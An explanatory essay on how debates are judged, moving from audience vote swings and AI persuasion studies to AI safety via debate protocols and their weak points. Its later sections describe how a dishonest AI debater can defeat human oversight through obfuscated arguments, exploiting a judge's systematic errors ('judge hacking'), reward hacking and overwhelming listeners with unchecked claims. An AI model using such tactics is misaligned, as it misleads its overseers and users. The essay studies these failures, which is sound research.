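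Von Wendt counted himself among the other 8 percent. He thought Bengio and Tegmark had much the stronger arguments, and looked to tone and familiarity to explain their defeat. One of his readers thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points but moved towards Bengio anyway, because LeCun and Mitchell had said only things he already knew and agreed with. A vote swing would have counted this reader for the side he thought had argued worse, because how far listeners move depends on how new the arguments are to them as well as how good they are.

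Organisers could learn more by recording each person's two votes together and asking for a reason. Change My View, a forum on Reddit, does something like this. A person posts an opinion, others challenge it, and the person awards a symbol called a delta to any comment that changed their view, with an explanation. The person who posted the opinion is the only judge. The training data in *Attentive Interaction Model* (Jo, Poddar and colleagues, 2018) cover the seven topics on which people changed their views most readily. Even there, only about 4 percent of comments (1,890 of 42,710) earned a delta.

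Jo and colleagues compared comments that earned a delta with comments that didn't. Challengers often corrected details and minor points, which tended to have little effect whether or not the corrections were valid. In one discussion, a person who worked with dogs called DNA tests worthless and mentioned a surprising result about his mother's ancestry. A challenger who explained how the tests work and where their limits lie earned a delta, but another who disputed the inference about the mother did not. A judge who counts successful attacks would give both challengers some credit. The opinion holder gives credit only if his opinion depended on the point. He knows better than any judge whether it did, but he may be too stubborn to admit it.

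### What moves votes besides argument

During election debates, some broadcasters display a moving line, known as the worm, that shows the average reaction of a small group of undecided voters. In 2010 the British broadcaster ITV used 20 voters, and the BBC used 12 for each candidate.

Davis, Bowers and Memon (2011), in *Social Influence in Televised Election Debates*, tested whether the line affects viewers' verdicts. They randomly assigned 150 students to two lecture theatres and showed both groups the last British election debate live on 29 April 2010, with a fake worm on top. Davis moved a baseline up and down from his office as the leaders spoke, and a program adjusted it differently for each room. In one room, the line rose 25 percent more steeply and fell 25 percent less steeply when the prime minister, Gordon Brown, spoke, and did the reverse for his rivals. In the other room, it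 favoured Nick Clegg, the Liberal Democrat leader, in the same way. The line was biased against David Cameron, the Conservative leader, in both rooms.

Afterwards, the researchers asked the students to put aside their party preferences and say who had won.

| Named as the winner | Worm favoured Brown | Worm favoured Clegg |
|---|---|---|
| Brown | 47% | 9% |
| Clegg | 35% | 79% |
| Cameron | 13% | 4% |

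These differences are large. Only 13 percent of the students said they were sure that someone had manipulated the worm, and leaving out the suspicious ones did not change the pattern. The effect also appeared among the 65 students who said they mostly disagreed with the worm. The worm also affected the students' choice of prime minister, even among those who had named one before the debate. Cameron won in larger polls, and 61 other students from the same campus who had watched without the fake worm were much more evenly divided.

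The effect on the public may well be smaller. Most of the participants were undergraduates, and the researchers measured their opinions immediately and then told them about the deception, so nobody knows how long the effect would have lasted. Each group also watched together in one room, where the participants could hear each other laugh or groan. With only two rooms, the reactions in one of them might account for part of the gap. Still, the direction of the effect isn't in much doubt. An earlier experiment with excerpts from a 1984 debate between Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale had found the same thing.

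The students' earlier preferences predicted their verdicts even better than the worm did. Of the 48 who had wanted Clegg as prime minister, 75 percent thought he won and 21 percent thought Brown did. Of the 25 who had wanted Brown, 60 percent named Brown and 28 percent named Clegg. The instruction to put party preferences aside evidently didn't remove their influence.

Durmus and Cardie (2018) studied this influence in *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, using votes from the website debate.org. Two people debated over several rounds, and readers voted on the winner. The collection contains 78,000 debates, according to *An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion* (2022). Readers could state their political and religious ideology in a profile, along with their positions on 48 "big issues" (*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online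 Political Debates*, 2026).

The profiles matter because researchers often compare the words of winners and losers to learn which kinds of language persuade people. If most voters on a site are religious, debaters who defend religion will tend to win there, and a program may classify their vocabulary as persuasive. Durmus and Cardie therefore accounted for the readers' political and religious ideology and found that prior beliefs mattered more in the votes than the debaters' use of language.

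Voters can be influenced by their prior beliefs without being unfair. A reader who knows a lot about a subject has beliefs that bear on which argument is better, and a good judge of evidence would use them. But this means the same debate could have different winners on different sites, so a report of the result should say who voted.

### AI systems against expert persuaders

The Project Debater vote involved one debate, one audience and no control group. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured changes in opinion much more carefully, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

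In the first three of their four studies, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100, then rated it again after a text conversation. Some participants talked with a person or an AI system that argued for the position, and the researchers didn't tell them which. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political, to show how much ratings change without any attempt at persuasion. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. The researchers instructed the AI persuaders, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, to persuade by giving information.

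The table shows how far each group of people moved the ratings compared with the control group, and how much further the AI systems moved them.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
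| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten positions they expected to argue best, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. None of the 275 people in the first two studies had an estimated effect above the AI average.

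These points measure average agreement on the scale rather than votes, so agreement could rise by 8 points without anyone changing sides. Hackenburg and colleagues also report how many people changed sides, which is closer to a vote. Among people who opposed a position at the start, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to other people, depending on the group.

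The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written at any point. The debaters trailed the AI systems in the same study by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points after. Their own improvement was about one point, which was small enough to be due to chance.

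Limiting the length and speed of the AI's replies had a much larger effect. The debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about a minute and a half to reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect, compared with only 75 percent for the number of *accurate* claims.

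The limit changed both length and speed, so it doesn't show which mattered more, and the comparison across groups can't prove that the claims themselves persuaded people. But participants were clearly bad at noticing errors. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had made things up. False claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones.

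This changes how to read the remark about strategies that humans fail to follow. Each of the 37 claims is easy to understand, but a listener can't check them all in a quarter of an hour. The worry about dropped arguments, that a debater could win by making more claims than anyone can answer, seems to describe fairly well how these systems beat the debaters.

The 2021 judgement that humans still prevail is therefore out of date, at least for written persuasion. But the experiment differed from an ordinary debate because the AI and the debaters argued for the same positions to different people, with no opponent to expose false claims. Human persuaders might also do better when speaking, or with an audience that already knows and trusts them.

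In the fourth study, participants could give any part of their own £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' increase of 6.6 pence.

Most of the shift in opinion didn't last. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. An organiser who takes the second vote right after a debate measures opinion when it most favours whoever has just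 persuaded the audience.

### Whether the more persuasive side has the better case

In the policy studies, AI systems and people defended identical positions, and the AI changed listeners' opinions more. Because the positions were the same, the difference must come from how the persuaders argued for them. Comparing two sides by how much they change an audience's opinions therefore measures the advocates along with the positions, and a large enough difference in skill can hide which position is better.

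The AI may still have argued better in one reasonable sense, since it gave more reasons and participants rated its arguments as stronger. Some of the models were also more accurate on average than the human persuaders, although others were far less accurate. A judge deciding who gave the audience more reason to agree should count the AI's true claims in its favour and its false ones against it, but the change in ratings counts both in its favour.

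How much a win by audience vote should change our beliefs depends on how often the winner would have won even with the worse case. Suppose a persuasive speaker wins the vote 95 percent of the time when she has the better case and 85 percent of the time when she has the worse one. If both were equally likely beforehand, a win raises the probability that she had the better case only from 50 to about 53 percent. A loss is far more informative because it lowers that probability to 25 percent. These figures are invented. Real ones are hard to get because they require questions with known answers, such as those in some experiments where judges read AI debates.

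Having the same speaker argue both sides would reduce the effect of the speaker's skill on the result. Suppose an AI system moves one group 13 points towards subsidising preschool and a similar group 9 points against it. Most of the system's skill affects both figures, so the 4-point difference depends more on the positions and on what the audience believed beforehand. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't run this comparison, because their persuaders argued only for the positions the debaters had chosen. The comparison still wouldn't separate the audience's prior beliefs from the quality of the case, and it would be unreliable if the system invented evidence more readily for one side.

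## How AI debate protocols define winning

When people debate, the audience's vote usually only decides who won. When AI systems debate, researchers can also use the verdict to train them, making the winner's moves more likely in future debates and the loser's less likely. If the judge prefers confident speakers, the systems will learn to sound confident, so the designers have to decide in advance what a win should reward.

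### A question, two answers and a judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed this kind of training for questions that are too hard for people to answer or check alone. People can train a system by showing it what to do. If they can't do the task themselves, they can often still judge the result, as with a robot that learns to do a backflip. But an answer may have a flaw that no person would notice. A second AI system could point it out, but its criticism might be flawed too, so the first system needs a chance to reply, and so on. The proposal turns this exchange into a game with five steps:

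1. Two AI systems see the same question.
2. Each gives an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the debate and picks the winner.
5. The winner receives a reward, and the loser an equal penalty.

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. One system answers Alaska and the other Bali, and the judge prefers Bali. The first system then says that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express passport takes only two weeks. The judge may feel sure after each statement and be wrong each time. The debate therefore continues until one system has nothing left to say that it expects would change the judge's mind, or until the debate reaches the limit.

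The judge's choice alone decides which system wins this game. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge that the winner is "the agent who said the most useful true thing", but a judge who could always recognise true statements wouldn't need a debate. Training rewards whichever side the judge picks, even if that side is wrong. The proposal therefore relies on the claim that it is harder to lie in such a debate than to refute a lie. If that holds, a system that expects a strong opponent does best by telling the truth. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds for a particular kind of question and judge.

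The systems choose their own answers and may choose the same one, whereas competitive debaters have to argue for the side they are assigned. Neither system therefore has to defend an answer it could tell was false. After training, people can ask a system for its answer without holding a debate.

### Why one path can be enough

A full case for vacationing in Bali would cover beaches, weather, cost and passports, with every objection to each point and every reply. Irving and colleagues describe this as a tree of arguments and a single debate as one path through it. They compare it to the board game Go, where the best first move depends on every way the game could continue. A beginner can't work through all those continuations, but can watch two strong players finish one game and count the score, which is some evidence about who had the better position.

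They make the idea precise by replacing the human judge with a computer program, *H*, that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The symbol ∃ means "there is", and ∀ means "for every".

| What the judge hears about question *q* | The answer is yes if | Problems this covers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing but the question | *H*(*q*) | P |
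| One reason, *x* | ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*) | NP |
| A reason and an objection, *y* | ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) | Σ₂P |
| Many reasons and objections in turn | ∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) | PSPACE |

The third row means that the first debater has a reason that satisfies the judge whatever the second debater replies. This is a winning strategy, as in Lorenzen's games. In the last row, the debate can be long, but its length must also stay within a fixed power of the question's length. This row covers PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a similarly limited amount of memory, even if it would need an impossibly long time. The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play gives the right answer.

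Counting prime numbers shows how this works. There are 8 primes up to 20, but suppose a debater claims 9. The rules require it to say how many are in each half of the range, and it says 5 up to 10 and 4 above. The opponent, who knows there are only 4 up to 10, challenges the first figure. The debater must then divide that half in the same way, and the opponent again challenges whichever part is wrong. Eventually the debater has to defend a claim about a single number, such as that 9 is prime. The judge never counts any primes, but can add up the figures and see that 9 is 3 × 3. Even if the range were far too large for the judge to count the primes in it, the last step would still be easy.

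Suppose a claim is true only if ten subclaims are all true, and each of those depends on ten more in the same way, for four levels. This gives 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 end points. If the claim is false, at least one end point is false, and a perfect opponent can reach it by choosing a false subclaim at each level. If the claim is true, every end point is true, so the opponent can't win. The judge checks only one of the 10,000 end points and gets the right answer either way.

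This requires debaters who always find the best move, which the theorem allows because it puts no limit on their computing power. It also requires a judge who decides the end point correctly. If the end point is whether a coin landed heads and the judge can't see the coin, the debaters have narrowed a large disagreement to a small one, but the judge still has to guess, and that guess decides the debate. In a long mathematical proof, the last step might use terms the judge has never heard. Irving and colleagues think a person could sometimes check such a step by its logical form alone, but they expect readers to feel uneasy about this.

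Ideally, AI systems in a debate would admit ignorance when a question is too hard to settle. The judge should reward this admission only if the system can defend it against an opponent that says the question has an answer. Otherwise, a system could avoid losing by saying that nobody can know anything for certain.

### What happens to unanswered points

Irving and colleagues reject competitive debate's convention on dropped arguments. Under their rule, a debater can win by exposing a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments, even if the others go unanswered. Without this rule, the debaters would have to cover the whole tree of arguments. In the preschool exchange, Ana's silence about primary schools would matter less if she had shown that Ben was wrong to say the gain fades.

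A debater who abandons one line of argument for another also loses. If the first system had replied to the case for Bali with "Wait, no... Hawaii!", it would have admitted that Alaska was a worse answer than Bali. A strict judge might treat Ana's last move the same way, although she changes only her reason, not her answer. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is unnatural for people, who learn during a discussion. They intend it for fully trained systems, which should have started with their best argument.

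The rule also works poorly for some arguments. Ten weak pieces of evidence can make a strong case together, and one mistake among them may hardly matter. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters could say how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent gains only by attacking overstated points.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment that shows how much a single rule can matter. Two programs debated which handwritten digit was in a picture. They took turns revealing pixels, six in total, to a third program that acted as the judge. One side argued for the right digit, and the other tried to mislead the judge. When the dishonest side had to name its digit at the start, the honest side won 88.9 percent of the time. When any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the dishonest side, the honest side won only 74.4 percent of the time, because the dishonest side could change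 its answer to fit the pixels already shown.

### From free debate to fixed rules

In late 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate on physics puzzles, with people standing in for the AI systems. One question was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a worse one. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues say they wanted judges to be right more than 90 percent of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

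The first debates were free-form, and each debater wrote up to 350 characters at a time. The dishonest debaters avoided precise answers, pretended not to understand questions and asked new ones to gain time. Often both debaters ended up repeating their best points. Even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate could not decide reliably.

The team then divided the debate into rounds. In each round, each debater makes a short argument from several claims and objects to the other's argument. Each debater then accepts or challenges the objections to their own argument, and one of the challenged objections becomes the subject of the next round. When no challenged objection remains, or the debate reaches its last round, the judge picks the winner of that round, who also wins the whole debate. Once the debate has narrowed to a weak point, a dishonest debater can no longer lead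 the judge away from it.

These rules made it more important to know exactly what each claim meant. One debater said that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its "displacement" increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" includes the air, its displacement does not increase. If it means only the ice, its displacement increases, but this doesn't make the water spill over. The debater could switch between the two meanings depending on which step the opponent attacked.

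Barnes and colleagues responded with cross-examination. A debater can question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, before it knew which step would be attacked. If the copy says that "the iceberg" means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step about spilling. If copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. Human debaters can't be copied as AI systems easily can, so they had to imitate this by going back and replaying part of the debate, or by calling in a teammate who had seen only the early part.

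By December 2020 the team had added more rules. The table is based on Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update*, which describes the problem behind each rule.

| Problem | Rule |
|---|---|
| The dishonest debater is evasive. | Each round narrows the debate to one claim. |
| Every claim is true, but together they mislead. | A debater can turn the debate to which answer the claims support. |
| It is unclear whether a statement counts as true. | The judge decides which of two answers is better. |
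| A debater changes what its words mean. | The opponent can cross-examine an earlier copy. |
| A debater keeps returning to the same question. | Choosing the next topic costs part of the debater's score. |
| An overconfident debater wins most rounds. | The score depends on how accurate its probabilities are. |
| The answer to one question depends on another. | Later answers take the questioner's earlier answers as given. |

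The rule about probabilities replaces winning and losing with a score. Suppose a statement has a 98 percent chance of being true. The honest debater says 98 percent and the dishonest one says 99.99 percent. If the judge picks whoever was closer to the outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98 times out of 100, so training would teach both debaters to exaggerate.

Barnes and Christiano instead score each debater by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. When the statement is true, the dishonest debater outscores the honest one by ln(0.9999 / 0.98), or about 0.02 points. When it is false, the honest debater outscores the dishonest one by ln(0.02 / 0.0001), or about 5.3. Over 100 such statements, the dishonest debater gains about 2 points and loses about 10.6, so the honest debater finishes well ahead despite doing worse in most rounds.

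Even this long list of rules didn't settle what a judge should conclude when a debater accepts an objection. In their early rules, Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that the objection would probably have held up if the debaters had argued about it, but doubted that this was right. A dishonest debater with a 10 percent chance of winning gains by raising any objection with a better chance of succeeding, even a bad one. An honest debater who is far ahead may accept a bad objection because a round about it would put the lead at risk. Human judges face much the same uncertainty when a debater drops an argument.

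### Flaws that neither side can find

The new rules depended on an honest debater being able to find the flaw in a false argument. Barnes and Christiano discovered that a dishonest debater can often build an argument that both debaters know is flawed, but neither knows where the flaw is. They call this the obfuscated argument problem.

The simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test proves that it has smaller factors without revealing them. A dishonest debater who denies this can pick some number *X* and claim that there is no factor below *X* and that there is none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't tell which one to challenge without getting closer to factoring the number, which is far too hard. If the dishonest debater keeps dividing each range, the honest debater has to guess at every step and will almost certainly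 end up in a range without a factor.

An honest debater could probably explain to a judge why this argument is suspicious, but Barnes and Christiano believe they could construct less obvious versions for every physics question they were using. They also give a general recipe, in which a debater defends a false claim *F* by picking a statement *A* that is about as likely to be true as false, then asserting both "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". The first assertion is false if *A* is false, and the second is false if *A* is true, so exactly one of them is false, but someone who doesn't know whether *A* is true can't tell which.

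The debater can defend each assertion in the same way, using a new uncertain statement every time. This doubles the number of steps at each level, but still only one is false. After ten levels there are 1,024 steps, so an opponent who has to guess would find the false one about once in a thousand debates. If only one of the 10,000 end points described earlier is false, a guessing opponent finds it once in 10,000 debates, so the single check that was enough with a perfect opponent is almost worthless.

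When a debater says, "There is a mistake in there somewhere, but I can't find it," either way of assigning the burden of proof can let a dishonest debater win. If the person who alleges a mistake has to point to it, an opponent can win with an obfuscated argument. If the allegation is enough, nobody can win with a long honest argument that depends on every step, because a dishonest opponent can say the same thing about it.

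Barnes and Christiano had no solution, and concluded that people could trust an argument only if it was short enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough to survive a few mistakes. They thought many important decisions had no supporting argument of either kind. They also gave up hope that debate could reach all of PSPACE in practice, because that result depended on debaters with unlimited computing power.

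A protocol could instead make the debaters write out the entire argument so that a judge can examine any part of it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this may be impossible. Even if an AI system can work out an answer in a short calculation, the version a person could follow may be far too long for it to produce.

### Winning without finding the flaw

Prover–estimator debate, a more recent protocol, gives the second debater an easier job. One system, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, compare this to code review, where a reviewer who can't find a bug may still have a good idea where bugs are likely and can ask for more tests there.

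The debate begins when the prover gives an answer and the estimator assigns it a probability. In each round, the prover divides the current claim into subclaims, and the estimator assigns probabilities to them. The prover also says whether the estimator's earlier probability for the current claim was too high, too low or about right, and picks one subclaim for the next round. In the last round, the judge decides the final point directly.

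The prover earns points by correctly predicting whether the estimator's probability for a claim is too high or too low. Suppose the estimator gave a claim a probability of 0.3, but its probabilities for the subclaims now imply 0.8. If the prover said that 0.3 was too low, it gains 0.5 points, multiplied by a weight that depends on the round. If it said that 0.3 was too high, it loses the same amount. The estimator's score is always the negative of the prover's. To win, the estimator therefore doesn't need to find a flaw, only to give probabilities that the prover can't reliably show to be too high or too low.

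In an obfuscated argument, one of ten subclaims might be false without either side knowing which. The estimator can assign each subclaim a 90 percent chance of being true and still conclude that the main claim is certainly false, because it can also estimate that exactly one subclaim is false. When the prover picks a subclaim, it will probably pick a true one, for which the estimate was off by only 0.1. If the prover obfuscates again at the next level, the estimator can assign 99 percent and be off by only 0.01. The prover gains very little from these errors. It also misses the reward given at the start for an answer the estimator considers likely, because the estimator has rejected its answer.

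An estimator can't win by doubting everything. An honest prover would pick the estimate furthest from the truth, say that it was too low, and do the same in each round. Eventually the estimator would have to contradict itself, or the judge would show that it was wrong. The weights grow from round to round, so the prover would then gain more than it had lost in all the earlier rounds.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win if it knows the answer to every subclaim that might come up and has a stable way of dividing the claim, meaning that small errors about the subclaims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. They measure stability with a number, *ρ*. The chance that the conclusion is wrong is at most *ρ* times the largest chance that any one subclaim is wrong.

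Suppose 8 out of 12 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most of them do. That claim fails only if at least two of the eight are wrong. If exactly two were wrong but nobody knew which, each of the eight would have a 1 in 4 chance of being wrong. The conclusion is therefore at most four times as likely to be wrong as any single study, and *ρ* is 4. If the conclusion needed all 12 studies to be right, as a proof needs all of its steps, one mistake would be enough to overturn it and *ρ* would be 12.

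A stable argument makes training much faster. In the example with 10,000 end points, an opponent who guesses needs about 10,000 debates to catch a single flaw. In prover–estimator debate, the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows with *ρ* raised to the number of levels. If *ρ* were 3, the four levels in the example would require 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 debates, multiplied by some constant. If every subclaim had to be true, *ρ* would be 10 and the advantage would disappear.

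When an argument is unstable under the protocol, an honest prover may lose with a correct answer, but a dishonest one still can't expect to win with a false answer. This is a sensible tradeoff when the aim is to avoid rewarding falsehoods. However, a win for the estimator doesn't show that the claim is false, because the prover may only have lacked a stable argument for it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues guarantee only that the estimator does well on average over many questions, not that the judge gets every question right. Their bound on the estimator's size includes the factor 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is about a billion for *q* = 10, so they assume that *q* is small. They prove that a good estimator exists by describing a procedure that already has access to the right answers, so researchers would still have to find one by training. The proof in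 an earlier version of the paper had an error in the definition of stability, which the July 2026 version corrects.

### When the judge makes mistakes

All these protocols leave the last decision to a judge, but the judge has few decisions to make. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), Brown-Cohen and other researchers count how many times a judge has to query the record of a debate. For a question of length *n*, debate can solve essentially all the problems in PSPACE with a number of queries that grows only with the logarithm of *n*. Each doubling of the question's length therefore adds about the same number of queries. The count doesn't measure how hard each query is, so a person might still need a long time to answer one.

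Asking the judge for only a few decisions saves time but makes each mistake matter more. Suppose the main claim is true, and the judge would decide 9,999 of the 10,000 end points correctly but would always call one particular true end point false. An opponent who knows this can choose the path that leads there and win every debate. If the judge instead made a random mistake once in 10,000 checks, the opponent could not predict it and would win about once in 10,000 debates. A judge with an excellent average record can therefore be useless against an opponent who knows which end points the judge gets wrong.

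According to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Voudouris and colleagues showed in 2026 that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and argued that diverse juries might reduce the risk. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) observed such errors in human judges, finding that rhetorical tricks moved their verdicts towards whichever side used them.

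The jury has to be diverse because a majority vote corrects only mistakes that its members don't share. Suppose each of three judges misjudges 20 percent of end points. If their mistakes are independent, the majority misjudges 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or 10.4 percent. If all three have the same misconceptions, the majority misjudges 20 percent, the same as a single judge. A diverse jury therefore leaves a dishonest debater fewer end points to aim for, but even one may be enough. In Carro and colleagues' tests of juries, weighted voting helped human judges, but no method they tried significantly improved the accuracy of groups of language models.

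Researchers call it judge hacking when a system wins by exploiting a judge's errors instead of by having the better case. The system doesn't need to intend this. If a phrase helps a system win debates, training will make the phrase more common, even if it is irrelevant to the question.

The details of training can make this more or less likely. People don't have time to judge every debate, so Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict a human judge's decisions and using its verdicts for most debates. The debaters could then exploit that model's errors as well as those of the people it imitates. Irving and colleagues also note that rewarding only wins encourages risky play. A system that is likely to lose can make a misleading statement that might turn the debate around without risking a worse result. If the judge scores how well each side did, a move that usually backfires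 lowers the system's average score.

Another danger is that once both systems have learned to be honest, they may forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any. One of them can then go back to lying and win for a while. Researchers can reduce this risk by making each system debate older versions of its opponent, although Irving and colleagues note that this isn't guaranteed to work.

The first results from training language models by debate give some support to both the hope and the worry. Kenton and colleagues studied reward hacking, in which a system gets a high reward without doing what its designers wanted. Carro and colleagues report that debate training reduced reward hacking compared with a standard method in which an AI model gives the feedback, and they call this the first evidence of such an effect. A likely reason is that an opponent can gain by pointing out an answer's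 flaws to the judge, while a model that scores an answer alone has to find them itself.

Wells and colleagues found that training with a weaker language model as the judge improved accuracy in mathematical reasoning, but that the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Researchers can't tell these effects apart by counting wins, because a debater will win more often whether it has learned more mathematics or learned what the judge overlooks.

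## How often judges of AI debates pick the correct side

To find out whether AI debate favours the truth, researchers test it on questions whose answers they already know. One AI system argues for the right answer and another argues for a wrong one. The judge's accuracy is the percentage of debates in which the judge picks the right answer, so a judge who guesses will score about 50 percent.

This test avoids most of the decisions that make debates between people hard to judge. Nobody has to decide whether a remark was an attack or whether a reply came too late, because a verdict is correct if it matches the answer key, whatever the judge's reasons. In the preschool exchange, researchers could test judges this way on whether the gain in the lottery study had faded by age ten, but not on whether the city should subsidise preschool.

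### What a debate has to improve on

An accuracy of 80 percent after a debate does not by itself show that the debate helped, because the judge might already have known 80 percent of the answers. Researchers therefore compare debate with direct answering, in which the judge sees the question and the possible answers but no arguments. In a variation, Carro and colleagues had each judge answer before and after reading the debate, which also shows how many judges the debate corrected and how many it misled.

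The other common comparison is consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. Researchers usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusted it would be right half the time. Consultancy resembles the usual way of training AI systems on human feedback, where a person rates an answer that no second system has criticised. If judges pick the correct answer more often with debate than with consultancy, the opposing debater probably helped them.

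Debate can beat consultancy more easily than it can beat direct answering, because a consultant who argues for a wrong answer can make the judge less accurate than having no help. If a judge scores 70 percent alone, 60 percent with a consultant and 65 percent after a debate, debate beats consultancy by five points but still leaves the judge five points less accurate than answering alone.

### Debates about a text the judge can't see

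Most of the early experiments used reading questions. Carro and colleagues report that in experiments by Parrish and colleagues (2022), short debates without full access to the text did not make judges more accurate. Michael and colleagues (2023) then let debaters read a text that the judge could not see, and judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Khan and colleagues (2024) also hid the text from the judge, but used language models as debaters. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and selecting for more persuasive debaters made the judges even more accurate. This was encouraging because persuasive skill could have helped the wrong side just as much.

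A judge who can't see the text has an obvious reason to listen to the debaters. In some of these experiments, the debaters could also quote passages, which the researchers' software checked against the text. If the question is whether a character stole a watch, and the honest debater quotes the sentence in which she hides it, the judge learns a fact from the text and may answer correctly without comparing the two arguments.

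Kenton and colleagues (2024) warned that letting debaters read a text hidden from the judge tests only part of what debate is for. A system far more capable than its judge would probably also reason better, and quoting the text can't make up for that. In their tests without a hidden text, debate did not consistently make judges more accurate than answering directly. It could even lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters, or if the same model was both judge and debater.

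### Human judges before and after a debate

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published a test with human judges and no hidden text. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about. For each pair, two copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 defended one statement each, in three turns of at most 100 words.

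One pair of statements concerns American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement is that the United States banned them, which held back an existing market. The false one is that the government paid for exploratory research and gave up after concluding that such flights were not viable. The debater with the false statement argued that supersonic passenger aircraft had never worked reliably and said, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Its opponent cited Concorde as a counterexample.

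The researchers collected 507 human judgments across five experiments, but the main comparison uses only 172 of them. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages they report.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 92 | 80 |
| Right beforehand | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
| Right afterwards | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
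| Average confidence before and after | 58 to 68 | 57 to 73 |

Judges' accuracy rose by a statistically significant amount after debate. It fell slightly after consultancy, though not significantly. Yet judges who talked to a consultant gained the most confidence, so a study that measured only confidence would have favored consultancy.

The debate group started below 50 percent because of how the researchers chose the judges. They first asked a general question, such as whether anyone had ever built working supersonic aircraft, and selected judges so that about half had the wrong belief. In the debate group, 20 percent of the judges with the wrong belief picked the true statement before the debate, and 44 percent did so afterwards. Judges with the right belief went from 62 to 70 percent.

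After a debate, 35 percent of the judges who had been wrong changed their answer, compared with 11 percent of those who had been right. After consultancy, the figures were 41 and 44 percent. This is good evidence that the debates moved judges towards the truth. If judges had changed their answers at random, accuracy could still have risen from a low starting point towards 50 percent, but right and wrong answers would have changed at the same rate.

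There is less evidence that the judges ended up reliable. With 92 people, the margin of error around 57.6 percent is about ten points, so their true accuracy could be no better than chance. If the two statements are equally likely to be true beforehand, a verdict from a judge with 57.6 percent accuracy raises the probability that the chosen one is true only from 50 to about 58 percent.

Judges were correct more often when they were more confident. When Carro and colleagues combined the main debate group with people who later discussed the debates in groups, 61 percent of the verdicts were correct. Among verdicts given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75 percent were correct, but these made up only 28 percent of the total.

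The researchers also looked at what would happen if three judges voted. They sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and combined the answers they had already given. In a confidence-weighted vote, a judge who is 90 percent confident can outweigh two who are each 40 percent confident.

| How the group decides | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
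| Simple majority | 31 of 72 (43.1%) | 45 of 72 (62.5%) |
| Weighted by confidence | 33 of 72 (45.8%) | 47 of 72 (65.3%) |

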